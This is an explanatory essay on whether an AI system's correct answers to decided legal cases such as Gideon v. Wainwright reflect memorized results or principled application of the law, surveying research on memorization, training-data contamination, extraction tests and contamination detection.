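# Memorized answers and principled generalization: what it shows when an AI system gets known cases right

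## What can a right answer to a known case mean?

One way to check whether an AI system interprets a legal text correctly is to give it cases that courts have already decided and compare its answers with theirs. A *reference case* is a decided case with an accepted answer, used in this way. A *canon* is a fixed set of reference cases, all of which the system should decide as the courts did. A company that governs its AI system by a written constitution can use the same method by writing cases with agreed answers. In both settings, the checker is looking for *fidelity*, which means applying a text as its accepted meaning requires, including in cases that nobody has decided yet.

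Decided cases are usually public, and most AI systems worth checking have learned from public text. Such a system may give the accepted answer because it can interpret the law, or because the answer was in its training material. How often recall explains a good score is an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to understand without a clear view of the possible explanations.

### How court decisions reach a language model

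A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This stage, called pretraining, runs over trillions of tokens and gives the model a grasp of language and a broad stock of knowledge (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*). Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use rewards, where a person or an automatic grader scores the model's answers and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model can get better at predicting a sentence by storing it or by learning the rule from which it follows, and nothing in this process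 determines which it does.

Court decisions make good training material because they are long, carefully written and often free of copyright. Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, including 40 million pages of American federal and state decisions and another 900,000 cases from 479 courts. The 900,000 cases came from CourtListener, a database that the nonprofit Free Law Project maintains and that anyone can download in bulk, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). *The German Commons* (2025), an open collection for German-language models, also contains court decisions, from the Federal Constitutional Court and several other federal courts.

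Training data can also include commentary on cases. The collection that Kandpal and colleagues built holds Wikipedia and thousands of open textbooks, in which a well-known case may appear many times in different words. Developers of commercial models seldom publish such an inventory, so we can only infer that their models trained on a given decision, though the inference is fairly safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the most advanced models are trained on an immense number of examples from across the internet. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, thinks it likely that modern models have trained on the same public court opinions that researchers use to build legal tests.

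### *Gideon v. Wainwright*

A single case can illustrate most of the argument. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) is among the best-known decisions in American criminal law. Florida had charged Clarence Earl Gideon with breaking into a poolroom with intent to commit a misdemeanor, which was a felony under state law. Gideon could not afford a lawyer and asked the judge to appoint one. The judge refused because Florida law allowed appointments only in capital cases. Gideon conducted his own defence, about as well as a layman could. The jury convicted him, and he received five years in state prison.

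The dispute was over a clause of the Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which gives the accused "in all criminal prosecutions" the right "to have the Assistance of Counsel for his defence". The justices already read this to require the government to supply a lawyer in federal courts to a defendant who cannot afford one, unless the defendant competently and intelligently waives the right. Gideon was tried in a state court, so the question was whether the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids the states to take away a person's liberty without due process of law, extends the same protection to state defendants.

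Twenty-one years earlier, in *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the Court had held that refusing a poor defendant a lawyer was not always unfair, and that judges had to look at all the circumstances. Betts was a poor man on trial for robbery in Maryland. He too had asked for a lawyer, failed to get one, defended himself and gone to prison. In *Gideon* the justices found the facts of the two cases "so nearly indistinguishable" that they could not rule for Gideon without overruling *Betts*, which they did unanimously. Justice Hugo Black pointed out that governments spend large sums on prosecutions and that defendants with money nearly always hire lawyers, which suggests that lawyers in criminal courts are necessities. He concluded that a defendant too poor to hire one "cannot be assured a fair trial unless counsel is provided for him". Florida tried Gideon again, this time with a lawyer, and he was acquitted.

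### Four explanations of one answer

Suppose a checker describes Gideon's trial to a model and asks whether he was entitled to a lawyer. The model correctly answers that he was, and at least four different things could explain its answer.

A right answer may mean only that the system recalled the result. The statement that Gideon won appears many times in the training text, and mentioning his name, or just the poolroom, is enough to make the system repeat it. It can do this without considering poverty, fairness or the Sixth Amendment.

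The model may instead recall the result together with its published reasons, which are easy to find in short form. The U.S. Courts' educational page *Facts and Case Summary* gives the facts, the ruling and the reasoning in a few paragraphs and quotes Black's central sentences. A model that reproduced the substance of that page would sound like a well-prepared student.

A model could also get Gideon right through a surface association, without remembering the case itself. Famous stories about a poor defendant with no lawyer tend to end in the defendant's favour, since those are the stories that people retell. A model could learn to associate such stories with that ending without learning any rule that connects them. Arvin discusses a similar worry, raised earlier by the makers of a legal benchmark, that a model might attend only to a key word, such as the name of the case.

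Finally, the model may apply the principle. It takes the rule that a state may not imprison a poor defendant without having offered a lawyer, finds the facts in the story that the rule depends on (a criminal charge, no money, no waiver, a prison sentence), and draws the conclusion.

The original question cannot distinguish among these, because all four lead to the same reply. Asking the model why may expose bare recall, but it helps much less with a model that has learned the published reasons, which are as public as the result. The explanation is also more text from the same model, not a record of how it reached its answer, so a model that answered by association could still produce Black's argument afterwards.

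A case whose familiar features suggest the wrong answer is a more revealing test. In *Scott v. Illinois* (1979), which reached the U.S. Supreme Court, Aubrey Scott was poor and had stood trial without a lawyer for shoplifting, an offence that carried up to a year in jail. The judge found him guilty and fined him $50. Scott lost in the Supreme Court, although surface association with Gideon's very similar story would suggest that he should win. Five justices held that the right to an appointed lawyer depends on actual imprisonment, and Scott had only been fined. Other boundaries of the right can be used as tests in the same way. In teaching notes to the Supreme Court's *Gideon* opinion, Christopher E. Smith warns students that the decision gives no right to a lawyer to a tenant facing eviction, a person facing deportation or a civil defendant sued for millions, however much they stand to lose.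 And in *Faretta v. California* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a defendant was free to refuse the public defender California's courts had forced on him.

A checker can also keep the facts and change the law, for example by asking how a Florida judge should have ruled on Gideon's request in 1950, while *Betts* was in force. The justices wrote that *Betts*, if it stood, would require them to reject his claim, so a model that applies the governing rule should change its answer with the date. A model that has only the association, or only the memory that Gideon won, has no basis for changing its answer.

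A model can also reason from a principle and get a known case wrong. Four justices dissented in *Scott*, and Justice William Brennan argued that the reasoning of *Gideon* reached every criminal prosecution, including those involving fines. A model that followed Black's reasons to their conclusion might well agree with Brennan and so miss the accepted answer. It could not find that answer in the text of the clause alone either, because the majority in *Scott* doubted that the drafters of the Sixth Amendment had meant to guarantee more than the freedom to employ a lawyer. Fidelity as defined above depends on the accepted meaning, and an attractive reason from one opinion is not enough to recover it because courts have built up that meaning over many decisions, sometimes by narrow votes.

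A harder problem with all these follow-up questions is that *Scott* and *Faretta* are also published, in the same databases as *Gideon*, and have their own summaries and textbook entries. A model may have memorized each case separately, including the exceptions, and would then pass a test that seems to measure its grasp of the rule's limits.

### Exposure, memory and kinds of test case

*Contamination* is the presence of test cases or their answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) extends the term beyond exact copies to paraphrases, translations and discussions of the test material, and lists several ways it happens. A developer may collect the test file along with the rest of the web. Blog posts and teaching materials may restate a problem in other words. Fine-tuning examples may resemble the test questions, and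 some developers may include test questions on purpose to raise their scores. *Gideon* can enter training data simply because it is a famous case that is widely reproduced and discussed. A textbook on LibreTexts, one of the sites Kandpal and colleagues drew their material from, reprints the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion.

*Memorization* is giving an answer because that case, or a copy of it, was in the training data. Contamination is a fact about the data, so it does not establish that a particular model memorized a particular answer. Reddy and Karmakar, who searched for exam questions online, note that finding a question on the web does not prove that a model has memorized it. A model can train on a text and retain little of it, or retain the text and still be able to work out the answer.

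*Principled generalization* is reaching the answer by applying the governing rule or reason to the facts, so that the answer changes when the relevant facts change. This last condition matters most because it lets a checker test a claim about what goes on inside a model. Gideon's poverty is relevant to his claim and the type of building broken into is not, so an answer based on the rule should change if he could afford a lawyer but not if the poolroom were a bakery.

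To test this, a checker needs cases that the model cannot simply recall. A *held-out case* is one that the developer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. Holding out *Gideon* would be a large undertaking, because the developer would have to remove the opinion, the later opinions that cite it, the textbooks and encyclopedia articles, and whatever people have written about the prize-winning book and the television film that tell Gideon's story. An *altered case* is a known case that someone has rewritten, either so that its answer should stay the same (an *answer-preserving* change, such as a new name and town) or so that it should change (an *answer-changing* one, such as giving the defendant a fortune). A *newly written case* is composed for the test and has no published answer. The model cannot have memorized the answer, but no court has ruled on the case either, so experts have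 to agree on what the right answer is.

### Why memory is not the opposite of understanding

Signs of memory do not necessarily count against a model. A good criminal lawyer knows by heart that Gideon won, but can also say what would have happened if he had been rich, or if he had been fined rather than imprisoned. Much of legal understanding consists of remembered material. A lawyer who had forgotten that the Court overruled *Betts* would apply the wrong rule, even if their logic was perfect, and Black supported his conclusion in *Gideon* with a string of earlier decisions.

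The lawyer and someone who has only crammed the list of results give the same answer about Gideon, quite possibly by the same act of recall. But if a fact that matters is changed, the lawyer's answer changes for a reason, while the crammer has nothing to go on or repeats the old result. Evidence that a model memorized a known case therefore doesn't show that the model lacks understanding. It means a checker can't use that case to decide either way, just as an examiner can't judge a student's understanding from a correct answer to a leaked exam question.

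A model's answers can also have different explanations from one another. A model might apply the right-to-counsel rule soundly to felony trials, for which its training text had many worked examples, but fall back on association in eviction or deportation cases. Saying that it "understands" or "merely memorizes" the Sixth Amendment could be too coarse to be very useful.

A checker tests a system on a known case to judge how it will handle cases whose answers nobody has written down, where the checker has nothing to compare its work against. Memorizing the canon would be adequate only if future questions repeated old ones. A pass should raise the checker's confidence less when a system without fidelity would also be likely to pass, as it would be with a case as famous as *Gideon*.

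Courts faced such cases in the years after 1963. They had to decide whether the right to a lawyer covered petty offences, which it did from 1972 wherever the defendant actually went to jail. They also had to decide whether it applied at a line-up after indictment and at a preliminary hearing (it did), whether it lasted beyond the first appeal (it did not), and whether the mere possibility of jail was enough, which was the question in Scott's case. An interpreter in the spring of 1963 who knew only that Gideon had won could not have answered any of these questions. One who had learned that poor defendants without lawyers win would have answered them all without hesitation, often correctly, but would have been wrong about Scott.

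## What does seeing a case in training do to a model?

A model trained on *Gideon* may have memorized the whole opinion, only the result, or nothing that a tester can recover. How much it memorizes depends mainly on how often the text appeared in the training data and how large the model is. How much a tester can recover also depends on how much of the text the question supplies. Researchers study this by asking models to continue passages from their training data, and by planting test questions in the training data of new models to see how much the scores rise.

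### Recovering text from a model

Training on a passage once makes its wording only slightly more probable, and later training on other text can undo the effect. After hundreds of passes, the original wording may be by far the most probable continuation, so the model reproduces it when someone supplies the opening words.

In the usual test for memorization, a tester gives the model the first part of a passage from its training data (the prefix) and has it pick the most probable token at every step. If the output matches the rest of the passage exactly, the passage is *extractable*. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of training data that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model is given "My phone number is" and produces the right digits, the number is extractable.

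They applied the test to GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The training data is public, so they could count how often each passage occurred in it. They required an exact match over 50 tokens, or about 25 words. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 19 percentage points to the share of extractable passages. The share also grew with the logarithm of the number of times a passage was repeated. Models seldom reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, but did so far more often for those that occurred hundreds of times. The largest model also completed more of the test passages when given longer prefixes, 33% after 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

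These percentages come from a sample that the researchers deliberately filled with repeated passages, so they show how memorization varies, not how much of its training data a model typically retains. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the 6-billion-parameter model memorized at least 1% of its training data.

A large model might also complete a passage it hasn't stored, because it predicts text well. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, an older model family of similar size trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of comparable size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones, so most of what GPT-Neo reproduced must have come from memory.

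A model may fail to continue Justice Black's opinion when given only its first sentence, yet continue it correctly when given a full page. Failure with a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has forgotten the text. This is one reason exposure is hard to rule out when a company keeps its training data secret.

Later work has extended these results to larger models and longer texts. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on texts that appeared 1 to 128 times in training, and reports that the larger models memorized texts after fewer repetitions. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, examined 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. However, Llama 3.1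 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it could produce almost the entire book from the first few words.

Commercial models have stored books as well. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 97.5% of one book nearly word for word. All the commercial models in the study also produced thousands of words of the same Harry Potter book. The longest unbroken passage from Gemini 2.5 Pro was 9,070 words, and the longest from GPT-4.1 was 821. Results for *A Game of Thrones* were much lower. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of it, which was still about 3,700 words. Output that did not match a book's wording often repeated its plot elements, themes and character names. Similarly, a model might no longer be able to reproduce the sentences of a court opinion but still have the facts and the holding, and someone testing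 its legal interpretation would need to consider that too.

### How much fits

A model can store far less than its training data contains. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training models on random strings. No rule connects one random string to another, so a model can only get better at predicting them by storing them. GPT-type models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

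Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from models that learned invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds roughly 0.8 bits per parameter for a family of small models that learned random labels. No single figure applies everywhere, because the experiments used different models and gave them different things to store. But in the random-label experiments too, the total stored grew roughly in proportion to model size.

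Even at the highest of these figures, a model has little room for its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or one byte for about every 2,000 bytes of training text. Text compresses well, but not nearly 2,000-fold. The outcome of a case, though, takes up almost no space. Once a question names *Gideon*, one bit is enough to record whether he won. A model can therefore lose an opinion's wording but keep its result, and an extraction test would miss this because it checks for exact wording.

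Extraction can also mislead in the other direction. Morris and colleagues point out that a model may output a text that it never stored. Their example is a training item that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic might produce the answer without having seen it. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the kind of text in question. If the reference model gives a text probability *q* and the trained model gives it a higher probability *p*, then

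memorization in bits = log₂(*p* / *q*)

and the amount is zero if *p* is no higher than *q*. Suppose a reference model gives a sentence a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it one in two. The trained model has then memorized about 19 bits of that sentence. A sentence that any competent model would predict counts for nothing, however reliably the trained model produces it.

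When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on real text, the models stored details of individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they stored less about each passage and relied more on general patterns. This is encouraging for principled generalization, but it describes the average passage and may not hold for a text that appears thousands of times.

### Why rare cases may have to be memorized

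It would be natural to treat memorization as a defect that better training will remove. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner may need it to be accurate on new cases. His definition of memorization closely matches the one in use here and turns it into a number. For a training example with a known answer,

memorization = P(correct after training on all the examples) − P(correct after training on all but this one)

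Suppose a training set contains hundreds of cases in which poor defendants went to prison without a lawyer and won on appeal, and only one, *Scott*, in which the defendant paid a fine and lost. A model trained without *Scott* would probably predict that Scott wins, but a model trained with it gets the case right. Including *Scott* greatly raises the probability of a correct prediction, so the model has memorized the case.

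Memorizing one case can help with others, because there may be other defendants who only paid a fine, and the model will now be more likely to get them right. Feldman's argument depends on data in which a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare, which is true of most collections of images and text. Some kinds will appear only once in the training data. Some of these are flukes that will never recur, and others are uncommon but real groups that will. The model has seen one example of each and cannot tell them apart. The safest policy is to memorize them all, since memorizing a fluke does little harm and ignoring a real group makes the model less accurate on every later member of it.

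Feldman turns this into an inequality. In its simplest form,

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a kind of example that appeared exactly once in the training data. His numerical illustration has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, with each kind's frequency inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's. For comparison, the best possible learner in a ten-category version of the problem would have an error rate of about 15%.

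The argument assumes that the learner cannot work out the answer to a rare example from the others. When a rule connects the cases, a learner that has the rule doesn't need an example of each kind. The argument therefore applies best to the parts of law where courts drew a line that the general principle did not dictate. A system faithful to the Sixth Amendment, for example, would have to learn the line between a fine and a jail sentence from *Scott* or from a text that reports it.

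The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on image classification and language tasks support Feldman's theory, though it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. If so, a model that has memorized *Scott* and *Faretta* separately might be better at deciding a case that raises both issues.

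### Planting test questions in the training data

Extracting a text from a model shows that the model contains it, but not how much the text raises a test score. To measure that, researchers train one model with the test questions in its data and another without them, then compare their scores.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch, adding between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to the training data. The set has 5,000 competition problems for which a model has to write out a solution. With up to about 10 copies, the models solved hardly more problems than models trained without any. At around 100 copies, performance jumped to its ceiling. By then the test made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training data, far more than an accidental leak would be likely to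 supply.

The models had learned very little mathematics from seeing the test. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero at every level of exposure they reported. But almost every model that had seen the test once gave the reference solutions a higher probability than the researchers projected for a model that had never seen it, even one with unlimited computing power. These models had learned something from the single copy, but not enough to write out a full solution.

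This kind of memory was also easy to disrupt. A model normally picks its next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly exposed models but cut those of heavily exposed ones by a factor of up to 40. When a model recites a long solution, one wrong token can throw off the rest. Recall is much easier when a checker asks only for the result of a case, because the answer is one word long. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that their models are small and that they tested only one benchmark.

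Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, used larger models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and a training set of 325 billion tokens. They tested translation and scored it with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. They first searched the training data for the test sentences and discarded about 10% of the test because it was already there. They then inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of the remaining sentences, with their translations, into the training data.

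Scores rose by up to 30 BLEU points for the larger model and by about 9 for the smaller. Very little of this was real improvement in translation, since the average gain on the planted test was as much as 26 points larger than on a newer test the models had not seen. Planting only the original sentences, or only the translations, had small and inconsistent effects. But planting both in separate places, so that nothing marked them as a pair, raised scores more than planting the translations alone. For a legal test, this suggests that a model's score might rise if its training data included the facts of a case in one document and its result in another.

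Even 100 copies made no appreciable difference for three languages that were almost absent from the training data (Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba). The models apparently needed some grasp of a language before they could retain sentences in it.

### What further training erases

The effect of seeing test material can fade with further training. Kocyigit and colleagues inserted the test at different points in training and tracked the scores. In German-to-English translation, early exposure produced a spike of about 70 BLEU points, which fell to about 40 after roughly 100,000 more training steps. Late exposure produced a lower spike but a larger lasting gain. Copies spread evenly through the training data had the most lasting effect. The researchers consider this arrangement the most realistic, since developers normally shuffle their data.

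*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) examined how the effect of contamination depends on the amount of training data. Even slight contamination raised scores when models were trained on the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. With more than five times as much data, models could forget test questions that had appeared 144 times in training. Many current models are trained on well over that amount, and Bordt and colleagues estimate that by the end of its training, Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data from the beginning.

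Schaeffer and colleagues found the same dilution on MATH. Extra training on fresh text improved the test performance of models that had never seen the test, but it hurt models that had seen it many times. Fine-tuning on MATH's official practice problems, which are separate from the test, improved the predictions of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and worsened those of models that had seen more. The heavily exposed models apparently learned some mathematics but lost more by forgetting solutions they had memorized.

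The conclusion that contamination fades is safe only if the later training data does not contain the test. Fresh text dilutes a planted benchmark because the benchmark does not appear in it, but a larger sample of the web is likely to contain more accounts of *Gideon*.

### Recall that survives rewording

In the MATH experiment, rewording a problem was enough to make memorization stop helping. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) shows that this does not always happen. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with a unique key and four possible values for a missing setting. A made-up private registry listed the correct value for each key. A model that had not seen a task's registry entry could only guess, and would be right 25% of the time.

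Singh then trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to an existing model. Each was trained on the entries for a different half of the tasks, with every record repeated 32 times. For every task, one adapter had therefore been trained on the answer and the other had not, so differences in difficulty could not explain the result. Across two models and two programming languages, exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points. The unexposed adapters stayed at about 25%.

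When Singh paraphrased the tasks, the gains hardly changed. When he renamed the database tables and data fields, the gains ranged from 2.80 to 5.60 points. The key stayed the same in every version, which probably explains why the effect of memorization persisted here but not in the MATH experiment. A case name could work similarly. If a checker rewrites the story of *Gideon* but leaves the name in, the model may still be able to recall the result.

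The design gives clear evidence of cause, but only for one kind of exposure. Singh added the records in a short, concentrated round of training after the models were otherwise complete, and he did not test what further training would have erased. He trained one adapter for each half, so the results may also vary between training runs.

### Semantic duplicates

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, asked how much related material gets into training data without being deliberately planted, as it was in the earlier experiments. They looked for *semantic duplicates*, training texts that are worded differently from a test item but contain what is needed to solve it. For example, one test item was to write a program that turns a nested list into a flat one, and the training data contained a program that did this with different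 names and a different method.

Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. The search covered a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model converted each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content had similar lists. For each test item, the researchers took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether learning each match would be enough to solve the item.

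By this measure, 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate. All the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had one. The team also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that Olmo's developers had used to report results. The developers have since corrected this.

On 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge caught at least 96% of the closest duplicates but wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. These false alarms could inflate the results, because one flagged match among several hundred was enough to count a problem as duplicated, so the researchers had a stronger model re-examine the flagged pairs. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far more than false alarms could account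 for. In other ways the search probably undercounted duplicates, since it covered only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed many partial matches.

Developers try to remove test material, usually by deleting training texts that share a long enough string of characters or words with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicates they had found. The best filter, a check for shared 50-character strings that OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The filters work as designed, but they can miss a paraphrase because it need not share any long string with the original.

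### Shallow generalization

Finding duplicates in the data does not show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues split three tests in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. The duplicates came with worked solutions by a stronger model. For each test, the researchers also chose a related one as a control, to see whether any improvement was more general. MuSR, the test with the largest effect, asks for multi-step reasoning about short stories. The table shows some of the results.

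| Test and training material | Accuracy on duplicated half (%) | Accuracy on other half (%) | Accuracy on control test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 (TrueDetective) |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, regenerated stories | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 (ARC-Challenge) |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
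| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 (HumanEval) |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the half with no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. Memorized answers cannot explain the gain on that half, so the model must have learned something that MuSR items have in common. Training on texts that resembled MuSR items without duplicating them made almost no difference. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a set of detective stories, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern *shallow generalization*, meaning that the improvement extends to unseen items of the same test but not to related tests of the same ability.

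The other two tests fit the pattern less well. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, so some of the supposedly unseen puzzles were not new to it. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen exercises by 7 points. They raised it by nearly 12 points on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, so the gains look like ordinary learning of Python.

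The case for calling the MuSR gains shallow depends on TrueDetective, which is a poor control. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before any fine-tuning, close to the 24% or so expected from random guessing, so the test may be too hard to detect a real improvement in the model's reasoning. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions and has little to do with logic puzzles. The researchers acknowledge both problems and describe the flat scores as only weak evidence against transfer. They have much stronger evidence that the gains spread within a test than that they don't extend to other tests.

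In another experiment, the researchers tried to reproduce a realistic rate of duplication. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. To apply this rate to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates, they put four rewritten versions of each of 125 stories into a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the set, accuracy on the other 125 stories was higher than after clean training, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 points for Qwen3.5-9B.

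These effects are large for so little exposure, but the "realistic" rate came from short Python exercises, for which near-copies are bound to be common. The duplicates also made up 5% of the training set, and the models went through them ten times. Part of Olmo 3's gain came from the clean model getting worse during training, from 57.4% to 51.0%. The two Qwen models are stronger evidence, because their clean versions improved and the exposed ones still finished well ahead.

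Spiesberger and colleagues also raise an objection to their own concern. If developers can cover every common task in training, it may not matter in practice that a model generalizes only a short distance. This objection is reasonable for routine programming, and perhaps for routine legal questions, but it is less convincing for fidelity, which includes cases that nobody has decided yet.

### Removing *Gideon* from the data

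Deleting the Supreme Court's opinion from the training data would not make *Gideon* a held-out case, because retellings of the case would remain. Every retelling that gives the result is a semantic duplicate, since a sentence saying that a poor man accused of breaking into a poolroom was entitled to a lawyer is enough to answer the checker's question.

A filter that looks for shared strings would catch some of them, because briefs and later opinions often quote Black's best-known sentences. But it would miss a textbook passage that explains the case in new words, and students learn cases mostly from explanations of that kind. The filter results above come from programming problems, so the proportion missed in legal writing could be quite different.

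Retellings may also strengthen one another. In their survey *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces together a memory from many partly overlapping texts. Accounts of *Gideon* overlap in this way. They are also scattered through the training data, the arrangement that had the most lasting effect in the translation experiment.

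Most court decisions appear far less often in training data. An unremarkable appeal may appear only once, in a bulk download, and the experiments suggest that a large model would retain little of its wording and might not retain the result either. Exposure can therefore differ enormously between two cases in the same canon, which affects how much evidence each correct answer provides. The cases people would think of first for a canon are likely to be the ones retold most often, and no developer could remove those retellings just by deleting the opinions.

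## How can one tell whether a model has seen a case?

Exposure varies widely between cases, so it helps to know which ones the model was trained on. If the developer publishes the training data, a checker can search it. Otherwise, the checker has to look for signs in the model's behaviour, such as text or probabilities that it would be very unlikely to produce without training on the case.

### Searching the training data

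Developers usually search for strings that a test item shares with the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) lists several rules for how much overlap counts as contamination. The developers of GPT-3 counted an item as contaminated if it shared 13 consecutive words with the training data. The developers of PaLM, a large Google model, did so if at least 70% of the item's eight-word sequences appeared in the training data.

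These rules miss semantic duplicates and also raise false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test with passages from Wikipedia. A model trained on Wikipedia has seen the passages, but not necessarily the questions. Legal tests would produce many such alarms, because one quoted sentence of the Sixth Amendment is enough to trigger a 13-word rule.

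The bigger obstacle is that commercial developers seldom publish their training data. Reddy and Karmakar used web search as a substitute. They took 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and searched for the opening of each. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results along with the correct answer. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. The rates for single subjects are much less reliable because each is based on few questions. The 66.7% for philosophy, for example, is six questions out of nine. A search engine also covers different pages from a training set, and some of the pages it finds may be newer than the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which no text entered its training data.

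### Marker strings

Test writers can make a test easier to find by putting a marker string (or "canary string") in every file. The string is a long random sequence that occurs nowhere else, so developers can keep the test out of their training data by deleting every document that contains the string. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends strict filtering of this kind and password protection for test files.

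A marker can also help check a finished model. Nobody can predict a random string, so a model that completes one has almost certainly trained on a document containing it. A model that can't complete the string may still give it a much higher probability than other random strings of the same length. Oren and colleagues mention an earlier statistic based on this comparison.

The method depends on developers respecting the marker and on people copying it along with the questions. Someone who explains a question in a blog post will probably leave the marker out. It is also too late to mark *Gideon*, because unmarked copies are widespread. A company that writes its own cases for a constitution could mark them from the start.

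### Completing a truncated problem

The extraction test described earlier also works on test questions, where it is called a completion probe. Anyone who can send the model text and read its reply can run it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether Qwen2.5, a family of open models with high scores in mathematics, could complete a problem from its opening words. One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test, asks for how many integers *n* greater than 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". The model completed the question word for word, then worked through a solution to the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, continued with a different question about divisors.

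The researchers then cut the problems in six collections to their first 60% and counted how often each model restored the rest exactly.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact completions (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, exact completions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

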